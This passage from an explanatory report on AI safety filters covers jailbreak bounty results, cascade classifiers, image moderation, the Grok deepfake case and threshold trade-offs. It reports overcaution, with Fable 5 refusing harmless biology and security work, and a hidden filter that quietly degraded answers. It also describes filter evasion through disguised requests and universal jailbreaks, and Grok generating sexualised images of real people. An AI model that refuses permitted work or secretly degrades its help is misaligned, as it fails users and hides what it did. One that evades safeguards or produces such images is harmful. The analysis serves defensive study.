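A system that was no better would therefore have at most one vulnerability discovered about 48% of the time. Even a system as weak as the old pair of filters would do so about 12% of the time. With a single discovery, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts and includes the measured rates of all four systems. The 48% would fall below 5% only if participants had made about 540,000 attempts and still found at most one vulnerability.

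The evidence for switching to exchange classifiers in general is better. All three newer systems read the prompt and answer together. Participants found eight high-risk vulnerabilities in them in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If all the systems were equally hard to break, a result this favourable to the newer ones would occur about 4.5% of the time.

These calculations probably understate the uncertainty because they treat attempts as independent, although one participant may submit thousands of variations on a single idea. The researchers also chose to exclude users with 5% or fewer of their queries refused from the count, because some might have been using their free access for other purposes.

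The contests also used different models: Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old filters, Claude Opus 4 for the next two systems and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last. Before testing the cascade, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria. They also raised the top reward to $35,000 and shifted more of the money towards universal jailbreaks. These changes probably helped participants use their attempts better, in which case the table understates the progress since the first two systems. The researchers kept the revised procedure for the final system, so it affects the comparison between the last two rows less.

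The time that attackers needed is also inconclusive. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the only high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, the longest time to a first discovery for any of the four systems. But a system with only one discovery has had fewer chances of a quick one, and the average discovery time for the cascade was slightly longer, at 33 hours.

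Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two text classifiers, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in 569,000 attempts. Participants also found none for the final system, but they made only about a third as many attempts on it, so this is weak evidence that experts would fail too.

The comparison on the 7,000 stored exchanges is better evidence that adding the probe improved security, because every classifier faced the same attacks. But people wrote those attacks against earlier systems and weren't trying to evade a probe. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, and Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming because developers who rely on fixed tests may end up with a filter that does well only on those tests.

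They also found that software faults could defeat the safeguards as effectively as a jailbreak. A cascade has more connections that can fail than a single filter does. If a fault keeps a flagged exchange from passing from the probe to the classifier, the exchange may go unchecked, so the provider has to test the whole chain as well as its parts.

### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning check

OpenAI also uses a cascade, but its first stage checks for topic rather than signs of harm. In GPT-5.6, a fast classifier checks whether a message is about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a safety reasoner similar to gpt-oss-safeguard determines which part of OpenAI's list of threats the answer falls under, if any, and blocks the answer if the risk is high.

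A topic is easier to recognise than a harmful purpose. Someone who presents dangerous work as ordinary vaccine research might get past a filter that looks for harmful intent, but the request would still be about biology, so it would reach the reasoner. However, every homework question about cells would go there too. In the cost formula, e becomes the share of traffic about the chosen subjects, so the method works best when few people ask about them. It would be expensive for a service used mainly by biologists.

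A topic filter can also fail if the attacker hides the subject. OpenAI may have reduced this risk by basing some of its topic classifiers on model activations, as Anthropic does with its probe. OpenAI screens the two larger GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with both activation and text classifiers, and a flag from any one of them escalates the message. It screens the smallest model, Luna, with text classifiers alone.

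For higher-risk uses, Sol and Terra have additional classifiers that monitor the model's activations for signs that it may be about to write something harmful. If they find any, the system pauses the stream while a separate check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Compared with the methods in the section on streaming, this avoids holding back every answer but still gives a slower classifier time to examine the suspicious ones. The user keeps whatever appeared before the pause, so the activation classifiers have to detect the signs early. OpenAI trains and tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ, which adds work to every release.

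OpenAI measured how much high-risk material the full cascade caught in a deliberately difficult test, which included borderline cases from real traffic, conversations supplied by its investigators and synthetic examples. Each figure is the percentage of harmful examples the system flagged.

| Subject | Prompts | Answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7 | 89.7 | 94.8 |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9 | 79.8 | 80.6 |

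For cybersecurity, the overall figure is less than one percentage point above the figure for answers. If all three figures describe the same conversations, checking the prompt caught almost nothing that checking the answer missed. If the two checks had failed independently, together they would have caught about 95%. In biology, the prompt check seems to add about five percentage points. OpenAI does not give false positive rates alongside these results, so readers cannot tell from them whether its cascade is more accurate than Anthropic's. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, which is consistent with the lower score for cybersecurity.

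For GPT-6 Astra, the next major model, OpenAI kept the improved classifiers and worked more on the model's own refusals. The later GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a provider needs both. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes independent tests of versions with different safeguards on. In one test of biological misuse, an early version with the external biological classifiers off rarely refused requests that earlier models had refused. Versions with all safeguards on refused them throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test even without the external classifiers. The full safeguards would have protected users of the finished product in either case, but for a time that protection depended on the classifiers alone.

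### A cascade for delivery messages

Companies that don't run a generative model use cascades too. DoorDash, a food delivery company, screens the chat messages that couriers and customers send each other. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025) describes how DoorDash's engineers began with three layers. A free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model examined the rest, and only 0.2% reached a slower and more precise model. After several months, the engineers had about 10 million examples and used them to train their own small classifier, which replaced the first two layers.

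The small classifier handles most messages in under 300 milliseconds, but those it flags can take up to three seconds. A cascade therefore concentrates delay and computing cost on a small group of users. At DoorDash, these are mostly people whose messages look abusive. With a chatbot that screens for weapons, the group would include many honest chemists and biologists, who would wait more often than other users even if the system never refused them.

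The cost depends heavily on how many messages go to the language model. In the 2025 article, the small classifier handles 99.8% of messages alone. Pereira, in a later talk also called *SafeChat*, says only that less than 10% go to the language model, and QCon AI's *After It Works* (2026) gives a similar figure for the broader moderation platform that grew out of the system. DoorDash handles more than 4 million chat messages a day, so escalating 0.2% of them would mean about 8,000 language model calls, compared with 400,000 at 10%.

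DoorDash has an easier task than Anthropic or OpenAI in one respect, because angry customers are usually not trying to get past the filter. If few people disguise abuse, a simple classifier can safely clear messages that look ordinary. But a probe would not help DoorDash, because people write the messages and there is no main model whose activations it could read.

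## Filters for generated images and video

Many image generators start from random noise and refine the whole picture over a series of steps. The early stages are too blurred to classify, so the filter has to wait for the finished image, whereas a text filter can check an answer sentence by sentence. Services that stream text must choose between delaying the output and showing it before it has been fully checked. Image services mostly avoid this choice because the check adds little to the several seconds that the user already waits, but they face it again if they show previews while the picture forms. The provider also pays to generate images that it then blocks.

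The prompt is a weaker guide to the output for images than for text, especially when the user uploads a photograph. Suppose a novelist asks for a book cover on which police lead a man away in handcuffs. The cover is harmless if the man is invented, but if the novelist uploads a photograph of a neighbour for the same scene, the result is a fabricated picture of a real person under arrest. A filter that checked the prompt and the photograph separately would flag neither.

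### From the prompt to the finished picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a typical order of checks. First, a language model compares the prompt with OpenAI's policy and refuses some requests before generation starts, which also saves computation. Next, classifiers examine any image the user uploaded. A further check considers the prompt and the uploaded image together to find malicious edits that neither would reveal alone. Finally, a safety model that can reason about both text and images examines the finished image before the user sees it.

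The combined check could detect that the novelist's cover shows a real person in a compromising situation, but it can't establish whether the neighbour agreed to pose for it. Providers partly deal with this by restricting uploads. In a letter to a US senator about its video generator Sora, OpenAI said that only some users could initially upload images or videos of people, and that its classifiers were particularly conservative for uploads.

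The last check must also cover any text in the picture, because an infographic can contain the same dangerous instructions as a written answer. In OpenAI's tests before it released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, a bioweapons expert judged a few generated images accurate enough that they might help a novice. OpenAI therefore wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images and tested the safety model on 772 pictures in this risk category. It reports that the model was about as accurate as its live text filters.

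Checking every frame of a video takes a lot of computation, so services often sample a few frames instead. If a service takes five evenly spaced frames from a one-minute clip, they are 12 seconds apart, and a violent passage lasting three seconds has only a 25% chance of containing one of them. Sampling one frame per second would always include part of the passage, but it would take 60 checks instead of five and create more chances for a false alarm. Even then, the frames don't include sound, and a movement may be threatening even if each still image looks harmless.

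### What the prompt check and the image check each catch

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how much each of the two checks contributed separately. OpenAI used prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an automated grader judged ten times whether each result broke the rules. The model has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons about the request before drawing.

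| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Images that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| Missed images as a share of all images | 0.9% | 0.8% |

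The two checks complement each other well. In instant mode, they together caught 96.1% of the forbidden images, close to the 97.1% expected if they had failed independently. In thinking mode, they caught 87.5%, compared with an expected 87.9%. In OpenAI's later figures for cybersecurity text, however, checking the prompt seemed to add almost nothing to checking the answer. The results probably differ because a prompt can reveal a purpose that the picture does not show, while the picture can contain something that nobody requested.

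The filters missed 12.5% of the forbidden images in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% outside it. The model made far fewer forbidden images in thinking mode because OpenAI had trained it to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so the share of all images that were forbidden and got past both checks was almost the same. The forbidden images it still made may also have been harder to recognise, which may partly explain the higher miss rate.

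Filters provide nearly all the protection for some subjects. In OpenAI's tests, the main Images 2.5 model produced safe pictures for 87.7% of the prompts meant to elicit hateful content, but for only 10.4% of those meant to elicit sexual content. The moderation system blocked 89.1% of the sexual requests, and 0.52% produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. If the filters had failed, most of the sexual requests might have succeeded.

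Across all subjects, 1.09% of the test prompts produced a forbidden image that wasn't blocked, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0 on the same test. The difference was not statistically significant. These rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, where far fewer people ask for forbidden images.

OpenAI marks the pictures it does release. Images 2.5 attaches information about a picture's origin in a standard format called C2PA and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks can help a social network or an investigator establish that a picture came from a generator, but they don't prevent abuse.

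### Matching known images and recognising new ones

To detect child sexual abuse material, providers also compare the hashes of uploads with lists of known hashes from organisations such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), so they don't need to hold the illegal images. Many systems use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when somebody resizes or compresses a picture. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for developers, recommends Meta's PDQ hash-matching tool and a separate YouTube tool for videos.

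Between April 2024 and March 2025, Anthropic detected and reported 859 known images that users had uploaded to its services. The figure does not include any new material they uploaded.

A newly generated picture won't match any hash on a list, so providers also need classifiers. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* describes two ways to build them. Some developers train a classifier on real abuse material, which the law allows very few organisations to hold. Others combine a nudity detector with a model that estimates age. The combination is easier to build legally, but it can miss abuse if the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. It could also wrongly flag a photograph of a toddler's rash that a parent took for a doctor.

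### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether a previously unidentified image is child sexual abuse material. It covers photographs and AI-generated images, and gives a separate signal if an image may be AI-generated. OpenAI trained and evaluated it with help from NCMEC, which provided controlled access to data from past cases. Approved organisations can use it for free. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations must have a way to review what it flags and report abuse to NCMEC. ROOST, which develops free safety software, built the classifier into its own review tool.

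OpenAI also published a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs. ROOST calls it the first for a classifier of this kind. Other developers have kept their results private, so potential buyers could not compare the tools.

OpenAI's offline evaluation used labelled images that it had kept out of the training data. The most troubling result in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) is that the main detection signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If real cases resemble the test images, abuse of Black children is more likely to go undetected than abuse of children in the other groups.

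The cause is still unclear. The racial tags are estimates, and Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance. They praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and argue that other classifiers probably have similar gaps. Two of the article's five writers, Camille François and Juliet Shen, have worked with ROOST, OpenAI's partner in the release, but the article's criticism relies on figures OpenAI published.

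The online evaluation used images that people had uploaded to OpenAI's services. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 200. The share of correct flags would rise from 20% to about 38%, and human reviewers would see far fewer innocent family photographs. The comparison does not show how many abusive images both tools miss.

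According to the model card, precision, the share of flagged images that are abusive, can differ greatly between real traffic and test data. Abuse images are much rarer among ordinary uploads than in a test set, so false alarms make up more of the flags. Precision also varies between services, so OpenAI's figure for its own users may not apply to others.

Early users of the classifier reported results that are hard to compare:

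- At fal, a company that runs image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. This is a measure of precision, and it would probably be lower if they had included less confident flags.
- At invideo AI, which makes a video generator, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. This depends on the company's rules for bans as well as on the classifier.
- SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. This measures how much it caught, and says nothing about false alarms.

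OpenAI acknowledges that the classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children and some demographic groups, and that the company has not tested it on video. A service that applied it to sampled video frames would be relying on untested performance. In the card, OpenAI also calls for independent tests that compare different companies' tools on the same material.

### Grok and photographs of real people

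The best-known failure of image moderation required no jailbreak. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could upload a photograph of a real person and ask Grok, the chatbot built into X, to alter it. *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*, an account by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, describes users prompting Grok to produce realistic images of women and children with their clothes removed. Vergnolle (2026) adds in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that a few words and a picture were enough.

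Most chatbot failures happen in private conversations, but Grok posted its images on X, where outsiders could count them. Computer Weekly reports that the research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. In 53% of the images, people wore what the researchers called "minimal attire", and 81% of those people presented as women. The category could include legal images, such as a swimsuit picture that someone asked Grok to make of themselves, so the 53% figure doesn't measure how many images were illegal.

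Vergnolle, a legal researcher, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, is more cautious and refers to images that "may amount to" child sexual abuse material. The exact number is uncertain, but both studies suggest the failure was widespread.

Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom that it had introduced measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the change but continued its investigation. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok's platform still contained such images. A stricter filter on new requests does not remove earlier images, so this finding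 alone does not show whether the restrictions had failed.

Grok's safeguards seem to have been weak from the start. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, its safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although an estimated 83.5 million people used Grok each month by the end of the year. A lawsuit accuses xAI, Grok's developer, of omitting standard guardrails. The accusation is unproven, but the simplicity of the requests supports it. A check that considered the photograph and the requested edit together could have refused many of the requests.

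The investigations have taken much longer than the restrictions. Ofcom must first issue a provisional decision, which CMS, another law firm, expected to take a few months in its commentary *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* Ofcom was still publishing updates on the case in October 2026. The UK Information Commissioner has opened a separate investigation. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission's decision was still pending on 3 December, when Vergnolle wrote that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

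### Blocking harmless pictures

Image filters also block legitimate work. In February 2023, *MIT Technology Review* reported that the image generator Midjourney was rejecting prompts containing words such as "placenta" and "fallopian tubes". The company wanted to prevent shocking or sexual pictures, but the word list also blocked anatomical illustrations. Checking the finished picture could have distinguished a medical diagram from pornography.

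The policy itself may require the system to block satire. In its tests of Images 2.5, OpenAI lists religious satire among the less common categories that its system should guard against, along with religious figures and compromising depictions of real people. The system blocked 23.9% of the test prompts across this group, and OpenAI does not give a separate figure for satire. The system could refuse a cartoonist's request to mock a religious leader even if every filter works as intended. Whether that is an over-refusal depends on whether one accepts the policy.

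OpenAI's published tests for image models use only prompts designed to break the rules, so they don't measure how often filters block legitimate requests. A system that refused every request would get a perfect score. Measuring over-refusals would require a matching set of legitimate requests, including ones for anatomy lessons, nude paintings and political cartoons.

Blanket restrictions on depicting real people have a similar drawback. A service that refuses every edit of an uploaded face prevents strangers from using it to humiliate someone, but it also turns away a family trying to restore a damaged photograph of a grandmother.

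### Legal duties for intimate images

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this removal duty, which helps limit the spread of an image once someone reports it but does not require a private image generator to refuse to make the image.

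The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* gives the maximum possible fine as £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue. In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology companies that they had weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. But it had acknowledged in February that the Act has limitations when applied to AI chatbots. Its investigation concerns X, the social network where people shared Grok's images.

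The European Union has banned AI "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule when it had yet to enforce the Digital Services Act against X.

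## Setting the threshold between over-refusal and under-refusal

A single threshold can cause both over-refusals and under-refusals. Suppose a filter meant to prevent poisonings scores four requests: two from people who want to hurt somebody, one from a parent asking about cleaning products, and one from a toxicologist. If the parent's request scores above the threshold and one of the harmful requests scores below it, the filter blocks the parent and lets the harmful request through.

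| Request | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request for a poison recipe | 0.95 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Toxicologist's question about a lethal dose | 0.75 | Allows | Blocks (error) | Blocks (error) |
| Disguised request for a recipe | 0.70 | Allows (error) | Blocks | Blocks |
| Parent's question about cleaning products | 0.60 | Allows | Allows | Blocks (error) |

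At a threshold of 0.8, the disguised request gets through. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 stops that request but also blocks the toxicologist, and at 0.5 the system blocks the parent too. No threshold gets all four right because the toxicologist's question scores higher than the disguised request, so the provider has to choose between blocking the toxicologist and letting the disguised request through.

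### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

Decision theory gives a simple rule for this choice. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C<sub>fp</sub> the cost of blocking a harmless request (a false positive) and C<sub>fn</sub> the cost of answering a harmful one (a false negative). If the system blocks the request, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C<sub>fp</sub>. If it answers, the expected cost is p × C<sub>fn</sub>. Blocking is cheaper when

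p × C<sub>fn</sub> > (1 − p) × C<sub>fp</sub>

which rearranges to

p > C<sub>fp</sub> / (C<sub>fp</sub> + C<sub>fn</sub>)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the system should block any request that is more likely than not to be harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the system should block a request even when 998 out of 1,000 requests like it are harmless. Whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm, the rule therefore creates a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the provider blocks on purpose.

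A classifier's score often isn't the probability of harm that the rule requires. Suppose developers train a classifier on data that is half harmful, and its scores are accurate for that mixture. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the request is harmful. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful in real traffic, the same score means odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. The 0.1% threshold corresponds to a score of roughly 0.91 on this classifier. A provider that set the score threshold to 0.001 would block far more requests than the rule requires.

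### Why nobody can measure the costs well

The harm from a false alarm depends on whom it affects and what happens next. A student who gets no answer about cells can open a textbook, but a nurse asking about an overdose may lose critical minutes. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that filters stopped some users' sessions with Claude Fable 5 mid-task, which can waste work already done. Falling back to another model reduces the harm to the interruption and the difference between the two models' answers.

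The cost of a miss is much harder to estimate. Most misses probably do no damage, because the user was only curious, never acted on the answer or could have found it elsewhere. A very few might contribute to a disaster. Suppose that a false alarm costs a user $1 in lost time and that a biological attack would cost $10 billion. If one missed request in a million leads to an attack, the average miss costs $10,000 and the threshold should be 0.01%. If one in a billion does, the average miss costs $10 and the threshold should be 9%.

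Providers won't learn from experience which figure is right. A provider that missed 50 such requests a day would expect one attack every 55 years under the first figure and one every 55,000 years under the second, so several years without an attack would be unsurprising under either.

The harm from a miss also changes as other tools improve. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, which was made public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before any other tool could, an attacker would have gained a great deal. Today every security scanner detects it, so a model that found it would give an attacker nothing new.

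Different kinds of harm need different thresholds. For a crude joke, a miss may cost little more than a false alarm, so a threshold near 50% is reasonable. With self-harm both mistakes can be grave, because a refusal may turn away somebody who was asking for help. Within cybersecurity alone, Anthropic distinguishes four categories for Fable 5:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
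| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised attempts to break into a system, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can better identify trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing logs | Allow |

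Anthropic prohibits the worst uses because they offer attackers far more than they offer defenders, which fits the rule closely. Authorised penetration tests raise the same difficulty as the fraudster's polite email, because a filter that reads only the words must assign the same p to a company's hired tester and a criminal who send the same request.

### Why most alarms are false

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate filter mostly flags harmless ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which one in 10,000 is harmful, and its filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table compares two false-alarm rates, chosen to resemble the refusal figures for Anthropic's latest constitutional classifiers and for the first version the company considered practical to deploy.

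| Per day | False-alarm rate 0.05% | False-alarm rate 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations caught | 950 | 950 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless conversations flagged | About 5,000 | About 38,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | 2.4% |

Both filters make the right decision on more than 99% of conversations, but most people they stop have done nothing wrong. If the provider banned everyone the second filter flagged, it would ban about 40 honest users for each person with a harmful request. A flag can still justify withholding an answer, even though it is weak evidence that the user did anything wrong.

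A filter whose alarms are nearly all false can still be worth running. If a false alarm does one unit of harm and a miss does 1,000, the 1,000 harmful conversations do a million units of harm a day without a filter. The filter with the 0.38% rate reduces this to 88,000, with 38,000 from false alarms and 50,000 from misses. The more precise filter reduces it to 55,000.

The result changes if a miss does only ten units of damage. Total damage would then be 10,000 units with no filter, 5,500 with the more precise filter, and 38,500 with the less precise one, so the less precise filter would do more damage than it prevents.

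The true share of harmful conversations matters just as much. If it were one in a million, the more precise filter would catch nine or ten harmful conversations a day and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Providers can only estimate this share, because they can't count the harmful conversations that every check misses.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

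A provider can lower the threshold in an afternoon, but each additional catch tends to add more false alarms than the last. Suppose the provider in the example above lowers the more precise filter's threshold until it catches 97% of harmful conversations, and false alarms rise from 5,000 to 38,000 a day. The filter then catches 20 more harmful conversations a day and blocks 33,000 more harmless ones, or 1,650 for each extra catch. By the decision rule, the change is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 1,650 times as bad as a false alarm.

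Improving the classifier changes the scores themselves. In the opening example, a better classifier might recognise the disguised request and score it at 0.85, while giving the toxicologist's request 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 would then handle all four requests correctly. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of harmful requests caught against the share of harmless ones blocked at every threshold. Each threshold corresponds to a point on the curve, and a better classifier raises the curve.

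The false-alarm rate can fall because the classifier has improved or because the provider has raised the threshold for blocking. A provider can even reduce false alarms to zero by never blocking anything. To show that the classifier has improved, the provider has to measure both false alarms and missed harmful requests on the same set of requests before and after the change.

### Fable 5's wide margin at launch

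Anthropic chose an unusually strict setting when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The company describes the safety margin in its cybersecurity filters as much larger than in any prior launch. Filters also covered biology, chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a filter was triggered in Anthropic's own apps, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

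Biology had the broadest restrictions, with most requests going to Opus. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but was no longer certain this was enough. One reason was a test in which models of Fable's class predicted how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. They did better than specialised protein models, without explicit training for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

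A wide margin also limits what attackers gain from a weak jailbreak. Suppose a disguise lowers any request's harm score by 0.15. If the threshold is 0.8, a harmful request that would have scored 0.9 falls to 0.75 and gets through. If the threshold is 0.6, the system still blocks that request, and the disguise works only on requests that would have scored below 0.75, most of which are less dangerous. Anthropic argues that the jailbreaks reported by the end of June had reached only these less dangerous requests or ambiguous behaviour close to them. A universal jailbreak that hides the harm completely would still get past a wide margin.

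According to Anthropic, the filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request was probably much lower. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% per request.

Some of the mistakes were hard to defend. Silicon Canals describes tests by The Verge and Business Insider in which a question about what mitochondria are went to Opus, as did questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* mentions that the model would not help a user edit a security architect's résumé. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, who found that Fable refused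 even to read a blog post if it touched on security.

Examples like these spread because they are absurd, so they don't show how often such mistakes happened. But even sympathetic users thought the filters were too strict. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026).

For one subject, the development of advanced AI models, Anthropic first tried a narrower, hidden filter. When a request seemed to concern this subject, the system reduced the quality of Fable's help without telling the user. In a statement that Willison reproduces, Anthropic explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After protests, the company called this the wrong trade-off and made the fallback visible.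 People wrongly affected by a hidden filter have no way to know or complain, though a precise one may interrupt fewer people.

### The August rewrite of the biology rules

In early August 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. Over several weeks, staff had rewritten its constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, with comments from experts inside and outside the company. They then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork should now usually reach Fable, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a less capable model.

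Anthropic attributes the improvement partly to a boundary that allows more requests and partly to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones. Raising the old classifier's threshold would probably not have achieved the same result, because that classifier was supposed to catch almost all biology, and a question about mitochondria is as plainly biological as one about a dangerous virus. Anthropic had to change which biology questions were forbidden, then train the classifier to distinguish them from the rest.

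The 85% reduction covers all biology fallbacks, including those that Anthropic intends, so it doesn't show whether the classifier now misses more dual-use requests. Suppose 1,000 biology requests used to fall back, including 100 dual-use requests that Anthropic still wants to divert. After the update, 150 fall back, which is a reduction of 85%. If those 150 include all 100 dual-use requests, false alarms have fallen from 900 to 50 and the classifier misses none of the 100. If they include only 60, false alarms have fallen to 90, but the classifier now lets the other 40 dual-use requests through.

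Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still generally flag harmful and dual-use research, but it did not publish a miss rate for either version. The update clearly helps ordinary users, but outsiders cannot tell how many more harmful requests, if any, now get through.

Cybersecurity has improved less. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the later Fable 5.1 and 5.2, tells users to expect high fallback rates even on routine security tasks. The page lists biology among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026.

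### How researchers measure over-refusal

The first widely used tests consisted of harmless questions that sound dangerous. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 such questions, including one about how to kill a process on a computer. It also has 200 similar-sounding questions that a model should refuse. OR-Bench, which Justin Cui and colleagues published in 2024, has about 80,000 harmless prompts written by language models, including a harder subset of around 1,000.

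These tests exposed crude reactions to single words, but they are less informative about current systems because developers have had years to train on the tests, and a short question differs from a long research project with dozens of files. A high failure rate on prompts written to provoke refusals also doesn't measure how often an ordinary user will be refused.

XSTest is too small to measure the low false-alarm rates that providers now aim for. If a filter flags none of n randomly chosen harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 250 prompts, the number of harmless ones in XSTest, that limit is 1.2%, or 24 times the 0.05% rate in the earlier example. Establishing a rate below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless prompts that resemble real traffic, with no false alarms.

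Fallbacks to another model also complicate testing, because a test that looks for refusals in the text will count the other model's answer as a success. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how this confused independent testers of Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch to Opus in a separate log instead of in the answer. Developers who used Fable 5 through its API got a refusal unless they had enabled the fallback.

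Some of the best evidence about over-refusal in a current model comes from tests meant to measure ability. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, scored Fable twice, once including the answers that Opus gave to blocked questions and once counting every block as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable dropped from second place to 94th. Each lost mark was a blocked question that Opus answered correctly, so the filters must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test.

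Other tests gave lower rates. Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, found that Fable fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Fable refused about 35% of the long practical tasks in Agents' Last Exam. Some of these blocks may have been correct under Anthropic's rules, since Anthropic considers some of the science subjects dual use. But the people who set these questions were testing knowledge and skill, not trying to build a weapon.

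### What an average conceals

On the Vals Index, which combines several tests of economically useful work, counting refusals as failures reduced Fable's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The filters had little effect on that index, but Fable's score fell sharply on GPQA Diamond, which is more relevant to scientists. Vals AI found that Fable refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

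The launch figure of fewer than 5% of sessions could hide the same pattern. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 sessions belong to biologists and that the filters interrupt all of them. If the filters also interrupt 3% of the other 9,800 sessions, or 294, the total is 494 sessions, or 4.94%. The average would be the same if the filters interrupted biologists and everyone else at an equal rate of 4.94%.

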